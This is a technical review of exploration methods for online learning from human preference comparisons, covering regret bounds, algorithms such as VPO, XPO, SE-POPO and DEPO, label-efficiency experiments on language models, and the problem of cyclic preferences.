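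The factor e^(2η) is also a worst case. The proof uses it only to bound how much the policies that generated the data differ from the current policy and the optimal one. If the probabilities that all these policies assign to each response stayed within a factor of 100 of each other, 100 could replace e^(2η). A developer can measure the ratios between successive versions of a model, but not between a model and the unknown optimum.

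Optimism avoids the exponential, but the logarithmic rate is an improvement only after enough rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ηd_E is smaller than √(d_E T) only once T exceeds η²d_E, which is 250,000 rounds for η = 50 and d_E = 100.

A developer who cares about reward alone might hope to weaken the penalty and keep the logarithm. Suppose π₀ gives the best response with probability p. Always giving it incurs a penalty of (1/η) log(1/p), so plain regret is at most

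(T/η) log(1/p) + KL-regularised regret.

A larger η shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. For the optimistic learner, the best η is of order √T, which gives a total of order √T, up to logarithms. For greedy sampling, the exponential limits η to about log T, which gives a bound of order T/log T. A log T bound on KL-regularised regret therefore doesn't let a learner beat the √T limit for plain regret, because it applies to an easier target.

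## Why can strong preferences make learning exponentially slow?

Suppose answers A, B and C have latent rewards of 10, 8 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A beats C 99.995% of the time and B beats C 99.966% of the time. If people compare A and B with C 1,000 times each, there is a 68% chance that C never wins, in which case A and B have identical records. If people compare A with B directly, they choose A 88% of the time, so A has a 99.8% chance of winning a majority of nine comparisons.

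The table shows how quickly a learner can tell A from B by comparing each with a third answer, the opponent. The last column gives the number of comparisons per answer needed for the difference between their win rates to reach two standard errors.

| Value of the opponent | A wins | B wins | Comparisons needed per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% | 99.966% | 18,000 |
| 4 | 99.75% | 98.2% | 330 |
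| 6 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 48 |
| 8 | 88.1% | 50% | 10 |

A large κ means that some comparisons are as uninformative as those with C. A learner that chooses what to compare each response against can avoid most of these comparisons, but several exploration methods for language models keep making them.

### Optimism in a single extra term

The bandit algorithms for linear rewards compute the uncertainty of each pair from a fixed list of features. Reliable confidence intervals are much harder to construct for a whole language model, so developers often sample responses from the current model and rely on chance for variety. In May 2024, three groups independently proposed nearly the same way to explore deliberately: *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024), *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO; Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), and *Self-Exploring Language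 Models* (SELM; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

VPO chooses the reward function R that maximises

ℓ(R) + αJ*(R),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the comparisons so far, and J*(R) is the highest KL-penalised value that any policy could reach if R were the true reward. If the comparisons leave a response's reward open, the bonus αJ* makes the learner assume that it is high, and the next policy tries that response. A larger α means more optimism.

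Adding a constant to every reward would increase J* without changing the likelihood. VPO rules this out by requiring the rewards to average zero under a fixed *calibration policy*, π_c. This also simplifies the bonus. If π_R is the optimal policy for R, then for every response a to a prompt x, the formula for π_R gives

J*(R) = R(x, a) − (1/η) log(π_R(a | x)/π₀(a | x)).

Averaging over prompts and over responses from π_c removes the reward, which leaves

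J*(R) = −(1/η) E[ log(π_R(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) ], with a drawn from π_c.

For example, suppose π₀ gives an old and a new answer equally often, π_c always gives the old one, and η = 2. If the new answer's reward is 1 higher, π_R gives the old one 12% of the time, and J* is −½ log(0.12/0.5), or about 0.72. If the new answer's reward is 1 lower, J* is about −0.28. Without any data on the new answer, both reward functions fit equally well, so VPO selects the one that gives the new answer the higher reward.

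In direct preference optimisation, the language model represents the reward function. The bonus becomes one extra term in the loss, (α/η) E[log π(a | x)], which lowers the probability of the calibration policy's responses and leaves more probability for other responses. Reversing the term's sign gives a pessimistic method for fixed datasets.

XPO and SELM use this term with the reference policy as π_c. The three methods differ more in the comparisons they request:

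| Method | Calibration policy | What people compare |
|---|---|---|
| VPO | any fixed policy | two responses from the current policy |
| XPO | reference policy | one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy |
| SELM | reference policy, which the latest model replaces after each iteration | one new response and two from an existing dataset |

The extra term is easy to program, but Xie and colleagues note that it makes the loss non-convex even for simple policies, and so harder to optimise. They expect the difficulty to grow as the penalty gets weaker.

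### Where the exponential factors arise

For linear rewards between −C and C, Cen and colleagues prove that VPO's KL-regularised regret is of order

e^(2C) × e^(ηC) × √(dT),

apart from a factor for how far π_c is from π₀. Their proof splits the regret into two parts. The first is the amount by which the learner underestimates the best achievable value. Because the learner maximises ℓ(R) + αJ*(R), this can happen only if its reward function fits the data better than the true one does, which limits the size of this part.

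The second part is the amount by which the learner overrates its own policy compared with π_c. The data limit a different error, the one in predicting people's choices between two responses from past policies. Converting between the two errors introduces both exponential factors:

1. Turning an error in a choice probability into an error in a reward difference brings in κ, which is about e^(2C) for differences of up to 2C.
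2. The past policies may almost never have given the responses that π_c gives. Their probabilities can be lower than under π₀ by a factor of up to e^(2ηC), and the square root of this enters the regret.

With C = 5 and η = 2, each factor is about 22,000, and together they multiply the regret bound by about 5 × 10⁸. In a simulation with ten responses, VPO had slightly more regret than plain maximum likelihood over the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. This was an easy case, because the rewards lay between 0 and 1 and η was 1.

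XPO avoids the second factor because one response in every pair comes from the reference policy, which is also its calibration policy. For rewards between 0 and R_max and N candidate policies, Xie and colleagues bound the final policy's gap by an amount of order

e^(2R_max) √(C_cov log N / T),

apart from polynomial factors in the reward range and logarithms. C_cov, the *coverability*, is the smallest number for which some single distribution gives every response at least 1/C_cov of the probability that any candidate policy gives it. It is never larger than the number of possible responses. The number of comparisons needed for a given gap grows with the square of the factor in front, which is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, for R_max = 10. Xie and colleagues call this exponential dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model".

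### Three responses are enough to get stuck

In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Gen Li and Yuling Yan prove that exponential delays can occur. An exponential upper bound alone does not show this, because the proof may be loose. They construct two problems, each with one prompt and three responses.

The first example is for VPO. Answer A is worth 1, B and C are worth 0, and the reference policy gives all three equally often. The learner may assign rewards between 0 and R_max. In the simplest version, the calibration policy always gives A. With probability 4/9, neither of the first two responses is A, so the learner has no evidence about A. Its bonus measures value relative to A, so it is largest when A gets a reward of 0 and the better of B and C gets R_max. The new policy almost never gives A, so the next comparison again involves only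 B and C. That comparison can help the learner tell which of the two is better, but the learner is exploring because it doesn't know how either compares with A.

With R_max = 10 and η = 2, the policy gives A less than once in 485 million draws. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 0.16, KL-regularised regret stays at least ½ per round for about ½e^(ηR_max) rounds, or 240 million here. The delay comes from the range of rewards that the learner considers possible, not from strong true preferences, since people would choose A over B only 73% of the time in this problem.

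A calibration policy that always gives the best answer is an odd choice, but the problem also occurs with a uniform one. Suppose there are only two answers, worth 1 and 0, and both are equally likely under π₀ and π_c. The first comparison is between different answers with probability 0.5, and the worse one then wins with probability 0.27, so both happen about 13% of the time. When they do, VPO gives the worse answer a reward of 10 and the better one 0, because this maximises both the likelihood and the bonus. From then on it compares the worse answer with itself. Xie and colleagues warn of this kind of failure when both responses come from the current policy, which is why XPO draws one from the reference policy.

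The second problem shows how that choice can fail too. A is worth R_max, B is worth R_max − 2, and C is worth 0. The reference policy gives A and B with probability 1/K each and otherwise gives C. With R_max = 10, these are the three answers from the start of the section. The opponent is nearly always C, and A and B nearly always beat it. Until one of them loses or they are compared with each other, the likelihood and the bonus are both highest when A and B each get a reward of 10. The learner therefore gives them equally often. It earns about 1 less reward per round than it would by always giving A, and for η = 2 its KL-regularised regret is about 0.66 per round.

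If K is 11,000, the learner has about a 75% chance of still being in this state after 1,000 rounds. Li and Yan prove more generally that, with probability at least 1/64, the regret stays above 0.01 per round for K or ½e^(R_max) rounds, whichever is smaller. The delay is therefore exponential only if the reference policy hardly ever gives a good answer. With K = 100, A would be paired with B about once in 100 rounds, and about a thousand rounds would be enough to tell them apart.

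Li and Yan apply this result to both XPO and SELM. It fits XPO better because the proof assumes a fixed reference model, and SELM replaces its reference model after every iteration.

### Replacing the opponent

SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, runs in stages. In each stage, the current policy generates one response and a fixed opponent policy, which is π₀ in the first stage, generates the other. The learner maximises the log-likelihood plus a bonus for the probability of beating the opponent, whereas VPO and XPO use a bonus for reward. Each stage outputs a random mixture of its policies, which becomes the opponent in the next stage.

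The data and the bonus both concern the probability of beating the same opponent, so this part of the proof doesn't divide by the slope of σ. After T rounds, the stage's policy beats the opponent almost as often as the best policy would. The difference in win probability is of order √(d log N / T), where N is the number of candidate reward functions, plus a term for the KL penalty.

Against a weak opponent, even a poor response can win almost as often as the best one. Chen and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for responses whose reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1. The gap in reward between such a response and the best one is at most 20R_max times the gap in their probabilities of beating that opponent. So when the opponent is strong, a small loss in win rate implies a small loss in reward.

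Suppose the best answer is worth 10, the first opponent's answer is worth 0, and each stage comes within two percentage points of the best possible win rate. For simplicity, each policy always gives the same answer. The first stage must find an answer that wins about 98% of the time, which is worth at least 3.9. That answer becomes the next opponent. The best answer beats it 99.8% of the time, so the second stage must find one that wins at least 97.8% of the time, which is worth at least 7.7. The third stage reaches 9.8. If the first opponent were never replaced, the learner would have to measure win rates to within a few hundredths of a percentage point to get beyond 8.

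The proof guarantees only a constant gain per stage, so it uses about R_max stages. The total number of comparisons is of order dR_max⁷ log N / ε² for a gap of ε.

Chen and colleagues found the exact bonus too slow because it requires new samples from the language model during every update. Their implementation instead uses the average of σ(−(1/η) log(π(a′ | x)/π₀(a′ | x))) over the opponent's responses a′. Like XPO, this version lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, but the incentive to do so weakens as σ levels off.

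Language-model experiments also suggest that the opponent matters. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model in two ways. The first compared two responses from the current policy, and the second compared a response from the previous policy with one from the reference model. After three iterations, the first model beat the starting model 92.5% of the time and the second did so 91.7% of the time, but their average reward scores were 0.21 and −2.63. This suggests that training against the weaker opponent mainly taught the model to beat the reference. The scores came from the same reward model that supplied the training preferences, so they don't show whether people would notice the difference.

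### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan change the opponent every round. Their learner compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and it uses the current policy as the calibration policy for the next fit. The bonus therefore favours responses that could be much better than the current ones, and the next comparison tests whether they are.

This solves both three-response problems. In the first, if the current policy gives only B and C, the optimistic learner assigns the highest reward to A, the untested response. It then compares A with B or C, and people choose A 73% of the time. In the second, if successive policies each give A half the time and B half the time, half of the rounds compare A with B. About 20 rounds provide ten direct comparisons, whereas XPO might need thousands of rounds to get one.

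For a single prompt and a finite number of responses, KL-regularised regret is at most of order

τ + K^β T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β = 1/η,

times a polynomial in the number of responses, R_max and log T. This assumes that whenever people prefer one response to another by odds of at least τ, the reference policy gives the better one at least 1/K as often as the worse one. The regret counts one response per round. Counting the other would at most about double the total, because it comes from the previous round's policy.

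With the penalty weights that developers use, this rate is almost √T. The exponent is 0.524 for η = 10 and 0.505 for η = 50. After a million rounds, T^0.505 is about 7% larger than √T. The factor K^β is also small, at 1.2 for K = 11,000 and η = 50.

### Two polynomial guarantees

Both papers claim a first guarantee that is polynomial in the reward range. Chen and colleagues published theirs earlier, but the two results cover different problems:

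| | SE-POPO | Successive policies |
|---|---|---|
| What the bound limits | comparisons needed for a good final policy | KL-regularised regret over all rounds |
| KL penalty | 1/η shrinks faster than 1/√T | any fixed η |
| Prompts and responses | many prompts; choice probabilities are linear in d features | one prompt and a finite set of responses |
| Reference policy | bounded KL divergence from the best policy | must not disagree too strongly with people |

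SE-POPO's bound doesn't imply low regret during learning. If each stage takes the same number of rounds, most people in the example see answers from the early, weaker stages. The bound for successive policies covers the learning period, but it is polynomial in the number of possible responses, which is enormous for whole texts.

A polynomial factor isn't necessarily smaller than an exponential one, either. For linear rewards, the d√(κT) regret bound for one-pass updating implies that about d²κ/ε² comparisons are enough. With d weights to learn, log N is typically of order d, so SE-POPO's bound becomes d²R_max⁷/ε². Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is smaller than κ only when R_max is above about 21, where the worst response would beat the best about once in a billion comparisons. SE-POPO has the advantage of sampling responses from a language model, while the one-pass method has to search all candidate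 pairs for the most uncertain one.

Li and Yan conjecture that removing every exponential factor must slow the rate, with an exponent that depends on β. They reason that a strong penalty slows learning because it holds the policy close to π₀. In their proof, the penalty matters because it keeps the policy producing poor responses, which leads to lopsided comparisons. If two responses differ by 10 in reward and are equally likely under π₀, the policy produces the worse one about once in 150 draws for η = 0.5, but only once in 485 million for η = 2.

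Neither SE-POPO nor the logarithmic bounds for KL-regularised regret disprove the conjecture. SE-POPO lets β go to zero, where the conjectured rate is also √T. The logarithmic bounds either contain a factor exponential in the reward range or assume the range is 1. Li and Yan leave open whether their exponent is the best possible. It is probably too large for very strong penalties, because it approaches 1 as η goes to zero, even though the optimal policy approaches π₀, which the learner has from the start.

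### Bonuses that depend on past comparisons

COPO, the method in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, adds a bonus of 1/√(N + λ) for a response that has appeared N times in the data, where λ is a small constant. Unlike the bonuses in VPO, XPO and SE-POPO, this bonus directly measures how well the data already cover a response. It is the usual uncertainty bonus for linear rewards in the special case where every response has its own feature.

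Long texts rarely repeat exactly, so COPO estimates the counts. It assigns random values of +1 or −1 to each occurrence of a response in the data and trains a small network to predict them. If a response has appeared N times, the best prediction is the average of its N random values, and this average has a typical size of 1/√N. A new response that resembles earlier ones also gets a small bonus, because the network gives similar texts similar predictions.

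Such a count does not depend on the opponent, so a thousand comparisons of A with C reduce A's bonus as much as a thousand comparisons of A with B, although they provide far less information about whether A is better than B. The constant in COPO's √T regret bound still grows exponentially with the length of the longest allowed weight vector.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues take the opponent into account in their method, DEPO. They start from SE-POPO's bonus for winning and add the uncertainty about the reward difference between the two responses. This uncertainty is a multiple of √(zᵀV⁻¹z), as in the linear bandit algorithms. The features come from the language model's last layer, averaged over the response and compressed to 512 numbers.

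If the weight vector has length at most S, DEPO's preference regret against its opponent policy is of order

√T log N + e^(O(S)) √d (√(T/γ) + 1/γ²),

where γ measures the diversity of the comparisons. In every round, the expected square of the feature difference must be at least γ in every direction. Without this condition, the second term is e^(O(S)) d√T. The exponential factor is back because DEPO's bonus depends on uncertainty about reward differences, which the learner has to infer through the slope of σ.

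The bound with γ can't be smaller than the other one, although Zhang, Tang and colleagues present it as an improvement for diverse data. They assume that feature differences have length at most 1, so the squares of their components in d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. This means γ is at most 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T. The diversity condition also becomes impossible to meet as learning succeeds, because two policies that both settle on the best response produce feature differences close to zero.

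DEPO's bonus may still be useful in practice. On one measure of how evenly the comparisons cover the 512 features, DEPO reached 81% of the maximum, compared with 77% for SE-POPO's bonus and 73% without a bonus.

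## Does choosing comparisons well save labels with real language models?

The largest reported saving in labels is tenfold, although choosing comparisons well accounts for only part of it. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at Google DeepMind on fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the result of conventional training on 200,000.

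The experiments started from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, already trained to imitate example answers. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, with one comparison per prompt. In place of people, a simulator scored both responses with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, then drew a choice with the Bradley–Terry probability. The experiments measured success by the *win rate*, the average probability that the simulator prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts.

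Labels arrived in batches of 64, and four methods used them differently:

| Method | Responses compared | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | two from the starting model | once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | two from the latest model | every 400 batches, by retraining from the start |
| Online | a random two of 16 from the current model | after every batch |
| Information-directed | the most informative two of 16 from the current model | after every batch |

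### How an ensemble expresses uncertainty

The information-directed method uses an *ensemble* in place of a matrix of past feature differences. An ensemble is a set of value models that learn from the same choices but start from different random weights. If the models make different predictions about a pair, past choices are not enough to determine which response is preferred, but if the predictions match, they probably are.

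The ensemble has 100 members, which share the language model's internal representation of a response and differ only in the small networks, or *heads*, that turn it into a reward. Each member adds the outputs of two heads, one fixed at its random starting weights and one trained on the choices. Where comparisons are plentiful, the trained head learns to cancel the fixed head's random output, so the members make similar predictions. On unfamiliar responses, the random outputs remain, so the predictions differ.

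For each prompt, the learner samples 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. Every member predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first response in a pair, and the learner requests a label for the pair on which the members' predictions have the largest variance.

If every member predicts an even split, the variance is zero and the learner skips the pair, because another random label would teach it nothing. The variance is also small when the winner is obvious. Suppose half the members put one response ahead by 4 and the other half put it ahead by 8. They disagree widely about the reward gap, but they predict similar probabilities, 98.2% and 99.97%. For a second pair, the members put the gap at −0.5 or 0.5, so they predict 38% or 62%. The learner picks the second pair, while Das and colleagues' rule would pick the first.

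One test prompt was to classify a remark about the water in vegetables as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral."

### The affirmative nudge

Both online methods train the language model on the value model's predictions. For a response Y compared with Y′, the training signal is

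p(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε.

A positive signal raises the probability of Y and a negative one lowers it. The small constant ε is the *affirmative nudge*. If the value model gives the better response a 60% chance of winning, the two signals are +0.10 and −0.10 without the nudge, and +0.12 and −0.08 with ε = 0.02.

Without the nudge, the win rate collapsed after some number of batches. Going back to an earlier version or lowering the learning rate limited the damage, but Asghari and colleagues got better results with the nudge. A constant added to every signal would have no effect on average if the responses came from the policy itself, but the learner draws each token from only the five most likely. For a randomly chosen response, the nudge therefore raises the combined probability of those five tokens on average, which may keep the model from drifting towards unlikely text.

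A penalty also keeps the language model close to a moving average of its recent weights. This average is the reference policy, and it changes as the model learns, so the logarithmic regret bounds for a fixed reference policy don't apply.

### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

The tenfold gain is a measurement. The paper also predicts that information-directed exploration with one million labels would match offline training with one billion, a gain of 1,000 times. This figure comes from fitting the win rate after n labels with the formula

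1 − ½(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each method.

According to these two figures, a 50-fold increase in labels raises the information-directed method's win rate as much as a 5,000-fold increase raises the offline method's. Under the formula, this requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method. The offline experiment stops at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends its curve by a factor of 5,000. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. Offline training could catch up with far fewer than a billion labels if the information-directed method levels off sooner, but no number of labels would be enough if offline training levels off first.

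### Updating online or choosing the pairs?

Both contribute to the tenfold gain. The Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter article, concludes from the win-rate curves that periodic and plain online training help but don't close the gap. The periodic method can't show an advantage at 20,000 labels because it first retrains after 25,600.

Going from offline to online training changes several things at once. The comparisons involve the current model's responses, the nudge takes effect, and the language model trains on eight ordered pairs per label instead of two. Many of these pairs match the highest-scoring of 16 responses with the lowest-scoring. Some of the online gain may therefore come from using the value model more intensively rather than from better labels.

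Going from online to information-directed training better isolates the effect of choosing pairs, since it mainly changes which two of the 16 responses the simulator compares. It also gives the value model a larger head, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head didn't help the other methods. The tenfold figure covers both changes, so the saving from choosing pairs alone must be smaller.

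The value model also mattered. Updating the language model directly from the choices, without a value model, worked somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online method.

### The same question with a fixed language model

An earlier experiment by the same group better isolates the effect of choosing comparisons. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) left the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged and trained only a value model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses, and the learner picked two for a simulator to compare. In the final test, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each new prompt, and the value model picked the one it scored highest.

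The best rule was *double Thompson sampling*. It draws two members at random from an ensemble of ten and compares the responses they score highest, drawing again if the two responses are the same. It matched the result of 30,000 labels on random pairs with about a tenth as many labels. The language model never changed, so this gain came from the choice of pairs.

A rule that favoured high-scoring responses but ignored uncertainty did less well. For example, on one prompt the simulator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but after 40,000 labels the rule still ranked the second higher. Double Thompson sampling had also ranked them wrongly at times, but its confidence interval always included the correct order, so it kept exploring and corrected the ranking.

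This experiment also tested the variance rule that the group later used on Gemma. The rule learned quickly at first but then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses labels to refine the scores of responses already known to be poor. This is probably less of a problem in the 2026 experiment, where the 16 candidates come from a model that improves during training and so include fewer poor responses.

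### Exploration bonuses have smaller effects

Exploration bonuses saved far fewer labels in experiments. Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO, which rewards responses that might beat a chosen opponent, by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in three iterations. In each iteration, the Llama model generated responses, a reward model labelled them, and the Llama model trained on the results. The main baseline was DPO with the same three iterations but no bonus.

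Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with error margins and added their own method, DEPO. The first two columns of results give win rates against the starting model, according to the reward model that supplied the training labels. The last column gives a length-adjusted score on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, which uses a different judge:

| Method | New prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
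|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 91.2 ± 0.5 | 36.1 ± 0.6 |
| XPO | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 91.6 ± 0.4 | 38.2 ± 0.7 |
| SE-POPO's bonus | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 92.4 ± 0.7 | 40.1 ± 0.7 |
| DEPO | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |

The starting model scored 10.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Repeated training without a bonus therefore added about 26 points, and the best bonus added another 5.

These results compare methods after equal numbers of iterations, but they also allow a rough estimate of the labels saved. On prompts like those in training, DEPO's win rate was 68.9% after two iterations and 74.1% after three. If it rose evenly in between, it passed DPO's final 72.5% after about 2.7 iterations. With equal numbers of labels per iteration, DEPO needed about 10% fewer labels than DPO to reach that rate. The same calculation with Chen and colleagues' figures gives a saving of about 6% for SE-POPO.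 On the AlpacaEval prompts, the savings are about 16% for DEPO and 11% for SE-POPO.

This result differs from the tenfold gain partly because the DPO baseline already collected fresh comparisons in each iteration. Three large iterations also give a learner few chances to use what it has learned, whereas the DeepMind learner could do so after every 64 labels.

The bonuses had a larger effect on programming problems, where a program won a comparison by passing more tests. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model initially solved 3.8% of the medium-difficulty problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark. It solved 14.5% after training with DPO and 18.8% after training with DEPO. On hard problems, the figures were 6.9%, 8.7% and 9.7%.

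Longer answers could account for part of the apparent benefit on chat prompts. Chen and colleagues report average answer lengths of 2,257 for DPO and 2,358 for SE-POPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, and explain that their simplified bonus encourages longer answers. The benchmark's length adjustment should remove some of this effect, but the reward model's win rates are not adjusted for length.

### What did DEPO's bonus actually do?

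DEPO is the only one of these bonus methods that measures how well past comparisons cover a pair, but this measure may have played little part in its results. To avoid generating new text during each update, Zhang and colleagues replaced the bonus they had analysed with a sum over past comparisons of

σ( (1/η) log(π(a′ | x)/π₀(a′ | x)) + b ),

where a′ is the opponent's response and b is the uncertainty of the pair. In this formula, b depends on a frozen model and on past data but not on the policy π. The policy can't increase b by trying unfamiliar responses, so b only changes how strongly each past comparison pulls on π.

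This change is tiny, because the method scales b to a typical value of 0.02, and adding 0.02 inside σ alters its slope by less than 2%. The logarithm also has the opposite sign from the one in SE-POPO's simplified bonus, so the formula raises the probability of the opponent's responses instead of lowering it. The sign may be a misprint, and the code may differ from the paper. But if the formula is right, uncertainty about the pairs can't explain much of DEPO's lead.

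DEPO's lead also depended on tuning the bonus weight. Its win rate on prompts like those in training fell from 74.1% to 72.2% when the weight was ten times smaller, and to 72.4% when it was twice as large. Both are about the same as DPO's win rate without any bonus. A developer would need extra labels to find the right weight, and those could easily outnumber the labels saved by a 10% reduction.

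### Choosing from an existing collection

Li and colleagues tested a different task, in which the learner chooses from a collection of existing response pairs. They trained a value model on features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and let each method select 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 64,000 prompts. The table shows how often the value model predicted the preferred response in new pairs:

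| Updating method | Random comparisons | Most uncertain comparisons | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training on stored comparisons | 69.5% ± 0.5 | 69.8% ± 0.4 | about 4,900 seconds |
| One-pass updating | 69.0% ± 0.6 | 70.4% ± 0.3 | about 1,500 seconds |

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty added 0.3 percentage points with conventional training and 1.5 with one-pass updating of the value model. The threefold speedup came from the one-pass updating, regardless of how the learner chose its comparisons.

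Most of the label saving that Li and colleagues stress was available without choosing the comparisons, because additional labels had little effect on accuracy. Their method used 6,400 labels, 21% of the 30,000 that passive learning used, and did about as well. But 6,400 random comparisons with conventional training came within a percentage point of their method.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests selection during online DPO. Its rule selects cases where the policy is uncertain, then filters them by the estimated reward margin. With equal budgets, the rule had little or no advantage over random selection. Other studies have found larger gains. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier work on active exploration reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts than their own.

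### How far can simulated choices be trusted?

In both DeepMind experiments, the simulator draws its choices from a Bradley–Terry model, so the value model's central assumption is true by construction. The task still isn't trivial, because the learner has to approximate the rewards of a much larger model. But the results can't show how well the method would work with people whose choices don't follow any single reward.

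The simulator is also an imperfect copy of human raters. In the 2024 experiment, its scores predicted the human choice in 75.5% of new comparisons on helpfulness. Some errors are unavoidable because people disagree, but others may be quirks of the simulator. Since the same simulator also judges the final model, a learner can score higher by exploiting those quirks. The AlpacaEval 2.0 results are more reassuring, since the advantage of the bonuses persisted under a different judge.

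Few of the simulated choices were lopsided. Dwaracherla and colleagues report that their simulator gave the same answer twice to the same question about 62% of the time on average. If p is the probability of one answer, the chance of a repeat is 1 − 2p(1 − p), so p(1 − p) averaged about 0.19. This is also the average slope of σ, which can't exceed 0.25. A typical comparison was therefore nearly as informative as one between equally good responses. The experiment hardly tests the case where κ is large and theory predicts very slow learning.

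Win rates also measure only the final model, so they leave out the regret from responses shown during learning. The information-directed method looks for the pair on which its ensemble disagrees most. Unlike Maximum-Informative-Pair, it doesn't first remove responses that are probably bad. In the example about vegetables, "positive" and "Neutral." can't both be the best answer, so at least one adds regret.

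A simulation by Li and colleagues comes closer to measuring regret. They split UltraFeedback into 20 parts and processed them in order to imitate users arriving over time. Their method earned more cumulative reward than showing random responses, the two with the highest scores, or the best and the worst. Because they used approximate matrix calculations, the algorithm they ran differs slightly from the one in their theorem. For the larger experiments, no theorem predicts a tenfold saving, because the whole network changes during training.

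### Products that learn from their users

Some products already update their models from users' choices. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. The context is the state of the code, the action is a suggestion or no suggestion, and the feedback is whether the programmer accepts it. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day.

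In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward of a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Unlike the latent reward in the theory, this reward is observable because the developers defined it by what users do, so the learner trains the policy directly on users' responses, without a separate value model. But when the model shows no suggestion, the learner gets no evidence about whether the programmer would have accepted one.

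Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The team updates this often because its training formula is valid only for suggestions from the current model. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54.

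Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on real interactions, producing a new version about every five hours. In A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The training signal is so noisy that the developers need large batches to make progress.

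These results support frequent updating, but they don't test whether choosing informative responses would help. Labels are also far less scarce in this product than in the experiments. The suggestion feature receives 400 million requests a day, so 25 to 33 million arrive during one update cycle, more than a thousand times the 20,000 labels in the DeepMind result. Even if only a small share of requests lead to a suggestion, saving labels matters less for such a product than for a developer who pays experts to compare long answers.

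## What does low regret mean when the value model is wrong?

Most regret bounds for comparisons assume realisability, meaning that some reward function in the learner's model class gives the true probability of every choice. When this fails, the learner still picks the function that fits the comparisons best. Regret computed from that function can be zero while people keep getting worse answers than they could have had. More feedback doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong function more precise.

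### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose people prefer answer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. This can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, their pooled choices form this cycle.

Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. No set of rewards can reproduce these preferences, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. If the learner compares each pair equally often, every answer wins half of its comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward. Every policy then has zero regret under the value model, including one that always gives A, even though people usually prefer C to A.

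The fit also depends on which pairs the learner compares. If it compares A with B nine times as often as each of the other pairs, the maximum likelihood rewards are about 0.29 for A, 0 for C and −0.29 for B. A now looks best, even though C still beats it two times in three. A bandit learner picks its own comparisons, so its early choices can determine which answer it ends up treating as best.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) explains that the fitted rewards in such cases rank responses by their *Borda score* when both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from one distribution. A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against random opponents. A learner can also use this score as its target, and a highest-scoring response always exists, whatever people's preferences are.

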